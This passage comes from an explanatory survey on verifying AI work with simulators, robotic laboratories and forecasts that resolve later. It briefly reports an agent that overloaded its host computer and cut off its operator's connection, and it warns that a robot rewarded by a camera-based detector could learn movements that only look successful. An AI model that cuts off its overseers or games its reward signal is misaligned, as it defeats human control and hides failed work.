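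In simulation, by contrast, an agent can return to any saved moment and look up where everything is. The survey reports that on 391 tasks with simulated robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 28% of the time using only the robot's sensors, 53% with unlimited returns to saved states, and 68% when it was also given the exact state of every object. Real robots offer neither advantage, so an impressive result in simulation can disappear on hardware even if the simulator's physics is perfect.

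Physical tests can also do damage. In software, one agent in the survey overloaded the computer it was running on and cut off its operator's connection. Isolating the computer would not stop an agent from repeatedly retrying a robot arm's movement while someone is standing next to it, so the robot needs its own limits.

### Who decides whether the robot succeeded

Even a careful physical trial needs a way to judge whether it succeeded. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared the availability and credibility of about 150 ways of judging robots. Availability is how early and often a method can give verdicts and how few resources it needs, while credibility is how much we can infer about the task from a high score. They found that credibility tends to fall as availability rises.

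| Source of the verdict | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person who watches the robot | Low: slow and expensive | Closest to what people want, though people can disagree |
| A written rule or formal check | High, once a program knows where everything is | Strong if the rule and the measurements are right |
| A trained model that watches video | High: a score at every moment if needed | Depends on how closely the case resembles its training data |
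| A signal from inside the robot's own model, such as its uncertainty | Highest: almost free | Indirect, because it describes the model more than the task |

This is a pattern in a survey rather than a measured law, and it only partly applies to written rules. Suppose the rule is that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. In simulation, a program can read the distance exactly, so the check is easy and reliable. On a real robot, the program has to estimate the distance from a camera, so the check is only as reliable as the estimate. Some of the most convenient rules, which test whether every object has ended up in the right place, work only in simulation.

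Many developers therefore use an image model to detect whether the robot succeeded. On a benchmark called FailBench, according to Li and colleagues, the best of thirteen such detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. If both shares are 0.77 and the robot succeeds on half of its attempts, 77% of the attempts labelled as successes are real successes. If the robot succeeds on one attempt in five, Bayes' rule gives only 46%. Using such a detector to reward the robot would be risky, because the robot could learn movements that only look successful on camera.

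People's verdicts can be used to train cheaper AI judges, as in RLHF, but these models have the same weakness. Wan and colleagues describe a recent variant in which an AI model generates a video of what a robot would do, and a person or another model judges it. If the video shows the robot succeeding where the real one would have failed, even a perfect judge will give the wrong verdict.

### Measuring the gap

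Few developers measure how well success in simulation predicts success on hardware, and Li and colleagues list this link among the things reports rarely state. Results are mixed where researchers have measured it. For *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026), researchers trained a robot to interact with simulated fish and then put it in a tank with live guppies. The better the fish model, the less the robot's results should change between the simulation and the tank. Even the best model left a significant gap, and the live fish behaved more variably than the simulated ones. Comparing the model with recorded swimming paths might not have revealed this, because a recorded fish doesn't react to the robot.

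An inaccurate simulator can still be better than real data, which also mislead when they describe a different situation. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), a business was about to change how it ran its supply chain and had no data from the new policy. Its simulator differed measurably from what later happened, but forecasting models trained on simulations of the new policy made smaller errors than the same models trained on real records of the old one. Early results from the new policy then improved the forecasts further. This evidence covers only two deployments of one simulator.

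### Physics questions made by a simulator

Simulators can also train AI systems that don't control machines. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) generated random arrangements of blocks, pulleys, springs and similar objects, simulated their motion, and turned the results into questions such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. They trained language models on these questions with RLVR, rewarding an answer within 5% of the simulator's. The training used no questions written by people. They tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students.

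| Model | Simulator's questions, before → after | Olympiad problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% → 12.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% → 16.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% → 17.0% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% → 21.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% → 17.4% | 35.6% → 40.0% |

With 77 problems, a gain of five points is about four more correct answers, but all five models improved. The largest of the Qwen2.5 models also gained 18 points on mechanics questions from an Indian entrance exam.

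The gains depended on removing questions that a model could answer correctly with the wrong physics. In one example, a block slides on a movable wedge, but treating the two as a single object still gives the right number. To find such questions, Prabhudesai and colleagues removed one part of the scene at a time, or fixed two parts rigidly together, and reran the simulation. They discarded the questions whose answers stayed the same, which were about 15% of the total. The smallest model reached 13.2% on the olympiad problems with this filter and 7.1% without it. Like the renamed trains in the previous section, the altered scenes provide information about correctness that the original verdict lacks.

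Some of the improvement may have little to do with physics. When the smallest model trained on 17,000 mathematics problems instead, it reached 10.0%, achieving more than half of the gain from physics training. The physics training also improved scores on mathematics tests. Practice at careful calculation could explain part of both results.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also suggest using the simulator's questions as a test, because models that do better on them tend to do better on the olympiad problems (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings). But once a model has trained on a simulator's questions, its score on them is a poorer guide to its ability elsewhere. The table shows that after training, Qwen2.5-32B answered more of the simulator's questions than Qwen3-30B did, but far fewer of the olympiad's.

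These results are consistent with the failures on the heated plate. An olympiad problem states its simplifications, such as a massless string or a frictionless surface, and a simulator can make the same ones. The "real" problems are examination questions with an answer key, so they didn't test the models on surfaces that were described as frictionless but had friction.

### Which errors real experiments can remove

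When a simulator may be wrong, an operator can correct it with real experiments, but these cost money and don't remove every kind of error. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) splits the simulator's error about the value of a plan into two parts. One comes from using the simulator in conditions that differ from those it was calibrated in, and experiments that assign actions at random can identify it. The other comes from the form of the model, and further interaction doesn't reduce it.

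Ordinary operating data may not reveal even the part that experiments can identify. If a shop orders 20 units a day and always sells out, its records can't show whether it would have sold 30. Updating the simulator from those records every night doesn't help, because they contain no day with a larger order. A revised version of *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) analyzes a case in which an untried action starts out worse than the usual one, improves steadily and eventually overtakes it. If the operator never tries it, the loss grows with the square of the time since it became the better choice, so doubling that time roughly quadruples the loss.

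Finding such a change has an unavoidable price. Let m be the least that one wrong action costs when nothing has changed. For a test with a false-alarm rate α and a chance β of missing a real change, Parikh and colleagues prove that

expected loss when nothing has changed ≥ m × (1 − α − β)

With a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% chance of missing a change, the operator must accept an expected loss of at least 0.75m, even if the simulator was right all along.

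One study compared strategies for stocking a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy did more than a few per cent better than following the original simulator. When unsold stock was expensive and demand rose unseen at many machines, limited experiments on some of the machines typically earned 72% more than following the original simulator, compared with 51% more for updating it from ordinary sales. When demand hadn't changed, the limited experiments cost about 2%, while two methods that could try unusual orders on any machine at any time lost between 16% and 96%. The simulator helped estimate what each experiment would cost and whether it was worth running, but it didn't help choose between experiments, since picking them at random worked equally well when demand had shifted widely. The fleet was also simulated, so these percentages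 may not hold for real machines.

To fix the error that comes from the form of the model, someone has to add the glued joint to the simulator or, as Astra did, take the measurements where the joint doesn't matter. If the agent kept fitting a single solid piece to all its measurements of the plate, taking more would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong conductivity.

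## Laboratory experiments designed by AI

A simulator can leave out physics that an experiment on real material can't. For example, a glued joint affects how a real plate heats up, even if nobody has thought of it. But an instrument only records something like a brightness or a row of peaks, which a person or a program has to interpret. In the three projects described here, AI systems chose experiments and robots carried them out. The readings were real, but the conclusions people drew from them were sometimes much less secure.

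### Cheaper protein from GPT-5's recipes

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, reported that GPT-5 had lowered the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a method of making protein without living cells. Chemists break bacteria open and mix the contents, called lysate, with DNA that encodes the protein and with salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. There are too many possible recipes to try them all.

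In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project in which GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding four copies of each of 78 recipes. A program rejected any plate that the robots couldn't make. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. The project tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates, in six rounds over six months.

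Each plate also had wells with 15 known concentrations of the same protein, used to convert brightness into an amount of protein, as well as positive and negative controls. On one plate, an error in GPT-5's code left out all the ingredients it had chosen except glucose and ribose, and the wells made no protein.

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues, which cost $698 a gram. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces, so it depends on a price list as well as a measurement.

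| | Published recipe | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate, as a share of the mixture | 30% | 25% |
| DNA (nanomoles per litre) | 8.7 | 5 |
| Cost of a litre | $1,676 | about $1,280 |
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.0 g |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

A litre of the mixture cost about 23% less and produced 27% more protein. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the published recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol already used less of both. The other ingredients account for only about $65 of the roughly $390 saved per litre. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from the protocol, while GPT-5 found mixtures that produced more protein with less lysate and DNA.

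After the third round, people also switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the lysate. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. The next round was much better, but nobody can tell which change was responsible because they all came at once. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and corrected stock solutions after GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe gave very different results.

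The figures for the older recipe came from the paper that introduced it. Testing it alongside the new recipes with the same batch of lysate would have shown how much of the extra protein came from the recipe rather than the laboratory. Lucky readings are less of a concern, because Smith and colleagues retested promising recipes in larger tubes. The six best cost between $422 and $470 a gram, so even the most expensive was 33% cheaper than the older recipe.

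The measurements don't show that the recipes make proteins in general cheaper to produce. When Smith and colleagues used one of the six recipes to make twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them, and a different test detected nine. GPT-5's explanations are less certain than its results. In the last round, recipes with spermidine typically produced about twice as much protein as recipes without it. But those recipes may have differed in other ways too, and Smith and colleagues say such explanations still need testing.

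### An additive for the Chan–Lam reaction

In OpenAI's second project, GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, a chemistry AI connected to a robotic laboratory at Molecule.one. They studied the Chan–Lam reaction, which uses copper to form the carbon–nitrogen bonds found in many medicines. The reaction combines a boronic acid with a second ingredient, and it works poorly when that ingredient is a primary sulfonamide, a type of molecule useful in drug research. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO.

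OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) gives the main result. Over 10,080 reactions, the project found conditions that raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%. Yield is the amount of product a reaction makes, as a share of the most it could make. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, report the same figures and explain the design. The robots tested each set of conditions on 96 pairs of ingredients (12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids). There were 53 sets of conditions in the first round and 52 in the second, and

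(53 + 52) × 96 = 10,080

The increase from 16.6% to 25.2% is based on just two of these sets, or 192 reactions. The other reactions helped find the better conditions and rule out other explanations. The number of pairs with a yield above 30% rose from 15 to 36.

The main control was the same mixture with the same amount of copper but no TEMPO. The first round also tested nine other oxidants, and most lowered the yield or made no clear difference, so not just any oxidant works. In the second round, yields generally rose with the amount of TEMPO, which would be unlikely if the effect were a fluke of one plate. The robots also tested a molecule with a similar bulky ring but without TEMPO's reactive part, and it did much worse.

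The yields are estimates. An instrument separated each mixture and measured how much light the product absorbed, compared with a known amount of caffeine. Products absorb light differently, so each yield also depends on a calculation that predicts how strongly that product absorbs. The supporting information for *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* omits the details of this calculation as confidential, so outsiders can't fully check the percentages. The comparison between yields with and without TEMPO is more reliable than the percentages, because an error in a product's predicted absorption multiplies both yields by the same factor.

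Chemists also repeated the reaction by hand at a larger scale for 14 pairs. TEMPO increased the amount of product for 11 of them, more than doubling it for eight, and reduced it for three. For four pairs, the chemists also measured the yield by nuclear magnetic resonance, which doesn't need a predicted absorption. Three yields rose (from 10% to 33%, 27% to 59% and 36% to 99%) and one fell from 49% to 42%. The chemists had chosen these four pairs because the pairs had done well with TEMPO in the robots' tests. The other ten pairs are a fairer test, since nine of their boronic acids were new to the project. TEMPO increased the amount of product for eight of those ten.

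No instrument can measure whether a result is new. Patrick Lam and colleagues had already used TEMPO in early work on the reaction, where it only occasionally did better than oxygen. Rzymkowski and colleagues make the narrower claim that nobody had shown TEMPO improves the reaction for primary sulfonamides compared with air alone. Four outside chemists reviewed the paper, and OpenAI reports that their assessments supported its view that the result was new. The paper thanks four chemists for their comments, including Lam. These chemists are well placed to know, but they could still have overlooked a paper that proves them wrong. OpenAI describes reproduction by independent laboratories as the stronger test, but none had reproduced the result when OpenAI published it in June 2026.

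People made important choices in this project too. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four of the highest-ranked to test. According to OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, they also made suggestions as the proposals developed. They removed one solvent from the plan because it might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. Three of the four held up in the laboratory and one failed. Nobody tested the thousands of proposals that the ranking and the chemists rejected, so three in four isn't GPT-5.4's own success rate.

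### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

An older project shows what can go wrong when software also interprets the measurements. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. After 17 days the laboratory reported 41 successes, which the original paper presented as new materials.

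Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, identified the products by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern that scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, producing a row of peaks. A powder that contains several compounds produces several overlapping rows. To identify them, someone has to guess which compounds are present, calculate the peaks they would produce, and adjust the calculation until its peaks match the measured ones. This fitting is called Rietveld refinement.

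A good match shows that the guess could explain the peaks, but another guess might explain them equally well, as with the heated plate. In the A-Lab, one program guessed the compounds and another did the fitting. Developers had trained the fitting program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing the mismatch in few steps.

Soon after publication Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis. Palgrave and the Princeton chemist Leslie Schoop tried to repeat it, and Palgrave told Chemistry World that they found "systematic errors all the way through". Their full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* by Leeman and colleagues (2024), examines 43 products, apparently the 41 successes and two that people had finished by hand. The argument has three main steps:

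1. Automated Rietveld refinement isn't yet reliable, so the software's report that a compound is present is weak evidence.
2. The predictions ignore disorder. They give each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random.
3. The disordered version of a predicted compound is often a material that chemists already know.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

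The target MgTi₂NiO₆ shows how the second and third steps are connected. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions. A 2005 study had already described a disordered material with the same proportions of each element, in which magnesium and nickel share the same positions equally. If the A-Lab's powder had this disordered structure, the lab had made a known material and not the predicted crystal. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), which describes attempts to make 34 predicted materials, explains that powder X-ray data can distinguish the two only if someone fits both the ordered and disordered structures to the data.

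Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, replied that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". They refitted all the patterns by hand, and independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. The new analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could produce similar peaks. They dropped one further compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets.

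The two sides disagreed partly because they defined success differently. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if the product is partly disordered, and by that standard 10% of the software's 40 positive results were inconclusive. If success means making a new material, Leeman and colleagues found no successes, and the correction largely concedes this.

The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues lists earlier reports of the same or related compounds for most of the targets. Counting its entries shows how closely success correlated with earlier reports.

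| | Made | Not made |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of the same or a related compound | 38 | 6 |
| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 |

*Targets of the A-Lab. "Made" includes the four inconclusive cases and two that people finished by hand.*

One of the 38 reports, about a natural mineral, came out after the A-Lab's paper was submitted. Still, the laboratory made at most four of the 13 targets with no earlier report (31%), compared with 38 of the other 44 (86%). Thirteen targets are too few for a precise rate, but the overall success rate is probably a poor guide to how often the A-Lab can make previously unreported materials.

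For the correction, people checked every pattern. The corrected paper says that the software may not identify mixtures conclusively but is generally reliable about a sample's main component. Automatic checks have also improved. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that tests several hypotheses about what a powder contains. UC Davis' *A New X-Ray Score to Distinguish Success and Failure in Materials Synthesis* describes the K-factor, a number that helps researchers tell whether a predicted material is present in the data or probably never formed. Neither can show whether someone has made the material before, which takes a literature search. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a 2026 review, still repeats the original figure of 41 new compounds despite the correction.

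### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a general form of this problem in the book *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. To test a detector, physicists would check whether it finds the waves that are there, but they need a working detector to learn whether there are any. Collins used the term "experimenter's regress" for this circle, in which people trust a result if the apparatus works but judge the apparatus by its results.

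The A-Lab's evaluation came close to circular reasoning. Its software looked for each target using peaks calculated from the predicted structure. The paper then treated the high success rate as evidence that the predictions were good. If the software tended to find whatever it looked for, the success rate would be high even if many predictions were wrong.

Scientists usually escape the regress by calibration, which means testing the apparatus on something they already understand. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin pointed out that Weber's critics had sent known pulses of energy into their detectors and detected them. Collins answered that this only helps if the pulses are enough like real waves. The same condition applies in the laboratory. Ginkgo's known samples contained the same protein as the test wells, in a similar mixture and on the same plate, so they were an excellent match.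 The A-Lab's developers trained their fitting program on eight patterns from a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two common compounds. It estimated the proportions in those mixtures well, but that shows little about how well it handles compounds with three or four metals that may be disordered.

Controls address a different doubt, whether something else caused the reading. The reactions without TEMPO are one such control, and the Ginkgo project's main comparison is weaker because it has no equivalent. For the A-Lab's X-ray patterns, the equivalent is to fit each pattern without the target. In the re-analysis, only fits that included the target were satisfactory for the 36 confirmed compounds.

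Replication by other people can expose mistakes that a laboratory makes every time. Four copies of a recipe on one plate show how much the readings vary, but they all share the same lysate, robots and price list. Everyone who wrote the Ginkgo paper works or has worked for the two companies, which also paid for the research, so a test by another laboratory would be especially useful. Outsiders can sometimes check a conclusion without repeating the experiment. In the A-Lab dispute, Leeman and colleagues did this by reinterpreting the recorded X-ray patterns.

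Because of the Duhem–Quine problem, none of these answers is a logical proof, but each additional check makes it less likely that every result is wrong in the same way.

### What a physical check costs

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate ideas without an experiment. Software tests usually take seconds or minutes, but a Ginkgo plate usually took 20 hours to incubate, and a Chan–Lam reaction took 18 hours. The A-Lab completed 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day.

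At the prices in the comparison above, the ingredients for a 20-microlitre reaction with GPT-5's cheapest recipe cost about 2.6 cents. At that rate, the project's almost 150,000 readings would need about $3,900 worth of ingredients, although the earlier recipes cost more. A laboratory also has to pay for plates, robots and the people who look after them. Over a year and a half, about 3.9% of the A-Lab's operations ran into a fault, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, and the affected task had to wait until a person stepped in.

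Smith and colleagues argue that their laboratory produced enough data for reinforcement learning. Robots can test thousands of answers at once, but they can't shorten a 20-hour reaction. Helff and colleagues used 500 training steps for their train puzzles, and those steps would take almost 14 months if each had to wait 20 hours for a result. In the protein project, GPT-5 used the results of each round to design the next. This approach needs far fewer rounds than RLVR.

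Noise makes small improvements hard to detect. After Ginkgo's staff improved the stock solutions, results from copies of the same recipe still typically varied by 17%. Averaging four copies reduces this to about 8.5%, and the difference between two such averages has an error of about 12%. One recipe therefore has to be roughly 24% better than another to detect the difference in one comparison with 95% confidence. Detecting smaller improvements requires more copies of each recipe, so fewer recipes can be tested.

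To limit cost, both OpenAI projects ran a fast check on thousands of reactions and a slower, more trustworthy one on a few. Chemists repeated the Chan–Lam reaction by hand for only 14 pairs. The slower check audits the fast one, which can favour the wrong answers. The protein recipe that was cheapest in tubes made 3.0 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the small wells, the lowest of the six finalists. Smith and colleagues think this is probably because the mixture gets oxygen more easily in a tube. A model trained only on readings from the small wells would learn to design recipes suited to low oxygen, and could learn to avoid the recipe that was cheapest in tubes.

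## Forecasts settled by later events

An election or a change in interest rates can't be repeated like a laboratory reaction, and people usually judge claims about politics and economics by how convincing they sound. A forecast that gives a probability for a specific event by a specific date allows a better check, because the event either happens or doesn't, however convincing the argument was. This empirical feedback arrives late and reveals little about any single forecast.

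### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the invented example below, a bold forecaster and a cautious one answer the same five questions.

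| Event | Happened? | Bold forecast | Squared error | Cautious forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts rates | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Government loses election | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Petrol gets cheaper | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Two banks merge | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Rail strike ends by Friday | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 70% | 0.49 |
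| Brier score | | | 0.1825 | | 0.17 |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% four times out of five. The cautious one scores slightly better because the bold one's single miss carried a penalty of 0.9025, more than the cautious one's total penalty across all five questions. Over many questions like these, the bold forecaster would score better only if right more than 82.5% of the time.

Neither forecaster can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q but states p. By that person's own belief, the expected squared error is

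q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects an error of 0.21 from forecasting 70% and 0.2725 from forecasting 95%.

Honest forecasting gives the best expected score, but not always the best chance of coming first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone forecasting American politics for 2025 before the 2024 presidential election. Many of the answers depend on who wins, so a forecaster who assumes one winner throughout has about an even chance of an excellent score or a terrible one. In a contest with many entries, first place may therefore go to someone who gambled and got lucky.

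One event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Before the US Senate elections of November 2026, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting) gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance in Iowa. On Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the price implied 43%. Turek won, but that result was only about 1.2 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the market's, so it is weak evidence that theirs was better.

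*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, gives Brier scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. The scores assume that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where counting hadn't finished. Good Judgment's figures show that about 0.012 of the 0.015 gap comes from Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were more confident of Democratic wins. If one national swing decided all four races, those results are closer to one success than to four independent ones.

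With enough questions, one can check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Even then, if 100 unrelated events each have a 70% chance, anywhere from about 61 to 79 may happen by luck.

### How ForecastBench draws and scores its questions

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters and the public. It is designed to use only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program writes the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

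The superforecasters answered one round, in July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that have been resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute then adds the market's average error over all the questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect:

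100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| System from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the market price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same kind of models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |

*Scores on 11 August 2026, from Dominus.*

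Everyone in the main competition, including the superforecasters, could see a market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. Later events decide the scores, but much of the information in the forecasts comes from other people's opinions. Without the price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%.

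### Models, superforecasters and the public in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. In early results on the questions made from databases, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters. The institute warns that comparing new systems with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

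The models overtook the public earlier. In an update written when GPT-4.5 was the best model, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI systems more directly by having them answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system.

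### Training a model on resolved questions

The Brier score can also serve as a reward in RLVR. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and 100,000 that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date before the question closed and gave the model headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was minus the squared error. It saw the questions in date order and only once each, because on a second pass it could remember what had happened.

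The researchers tested the model on 1,265 later questions. To measure calibration, they sorted the forecasts into ten groups by probability and averaged the gap between each group's predicted probability and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
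| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Combining seven forecasts explains part of the improvement, but a version trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions reached 0.199 without combining forecasts. The market was still much more accurate than any of the models.

Training with a score that rewards honesty didn't guarantee honest forecasts. The standard training method divides the differences in reward between answers to the same question by their spread, so a disastrous miss counts little more than a mild one. A model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when the division was removed. Many of these extreme forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, including one that gave no chance that President Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press conference.

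In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name an outcome, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state its confidence. The model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Under their version of the Brier score, an answer given with zero confidence scores 0, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scores only 0.01 on average. When they added a bonus for correct answers, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to 4% and accuracy improved.

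### Answers that leak into backtests

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if from a date before they happened. The model may have information that nobody had at that date, some of it from the choice of questions. For example, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that can identify this as a question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because the question is already settled and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that timing revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another.

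Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages were old, their ranking seemed to reflect what happened later. Training data is another source of leakage, because for some models it includes information about events after their stated cutoff dates.

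Questions written from news articles can contain the answer. Chandak and colleagues found the answer in over 40% of the questions they selected, and training on unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting. They removed the leaks and took background articles only from fixed monthly archives, using articles published at least a month before each event.

Leaks can matter a lot when the claimed advantage is small. One AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 backtested questions, slightly better than a human crowd's 0.0952. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, reports that an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed, and considers leakage plausible. ForecastBench avoids these problems by asking only about future events, although its forecasters can still copy other people's predictions.

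### Disputed outcomes and rare events

Someone has to decide what happened, which in the question about the press conference, for instance, might mean ruling on whether "Ukrainian" counts as "Ukraine". According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways, and an automated method they used in earlier work was wrong 1–5% of the time. Such errors change which forecast scores best. If 3% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, events with a true probability of 99% will appear to happen about 96% of the time, so a forecaster will score best by saying 96%.

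When events are rare, a forecaster can score well without being able to tell which ones will happen. If 5% of the events in a set happen, always answering 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of 3,000 Polymarket questions, compares each model with a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen.

The Brier score also gives little credit for predicting rare events well. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are even bets and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but always says 50% on the even bets scores 0.125. One who says 5% for every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even bets scores about 0.10, which ranks higher because lower scores are better. Saying 1% when the true chance is 5% adds only 0.0016 to the expected score, but an insurer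 who set premiums using the 1% figure would collect about a fifth of the money needed to pay claims.

### Questions that resolve too late

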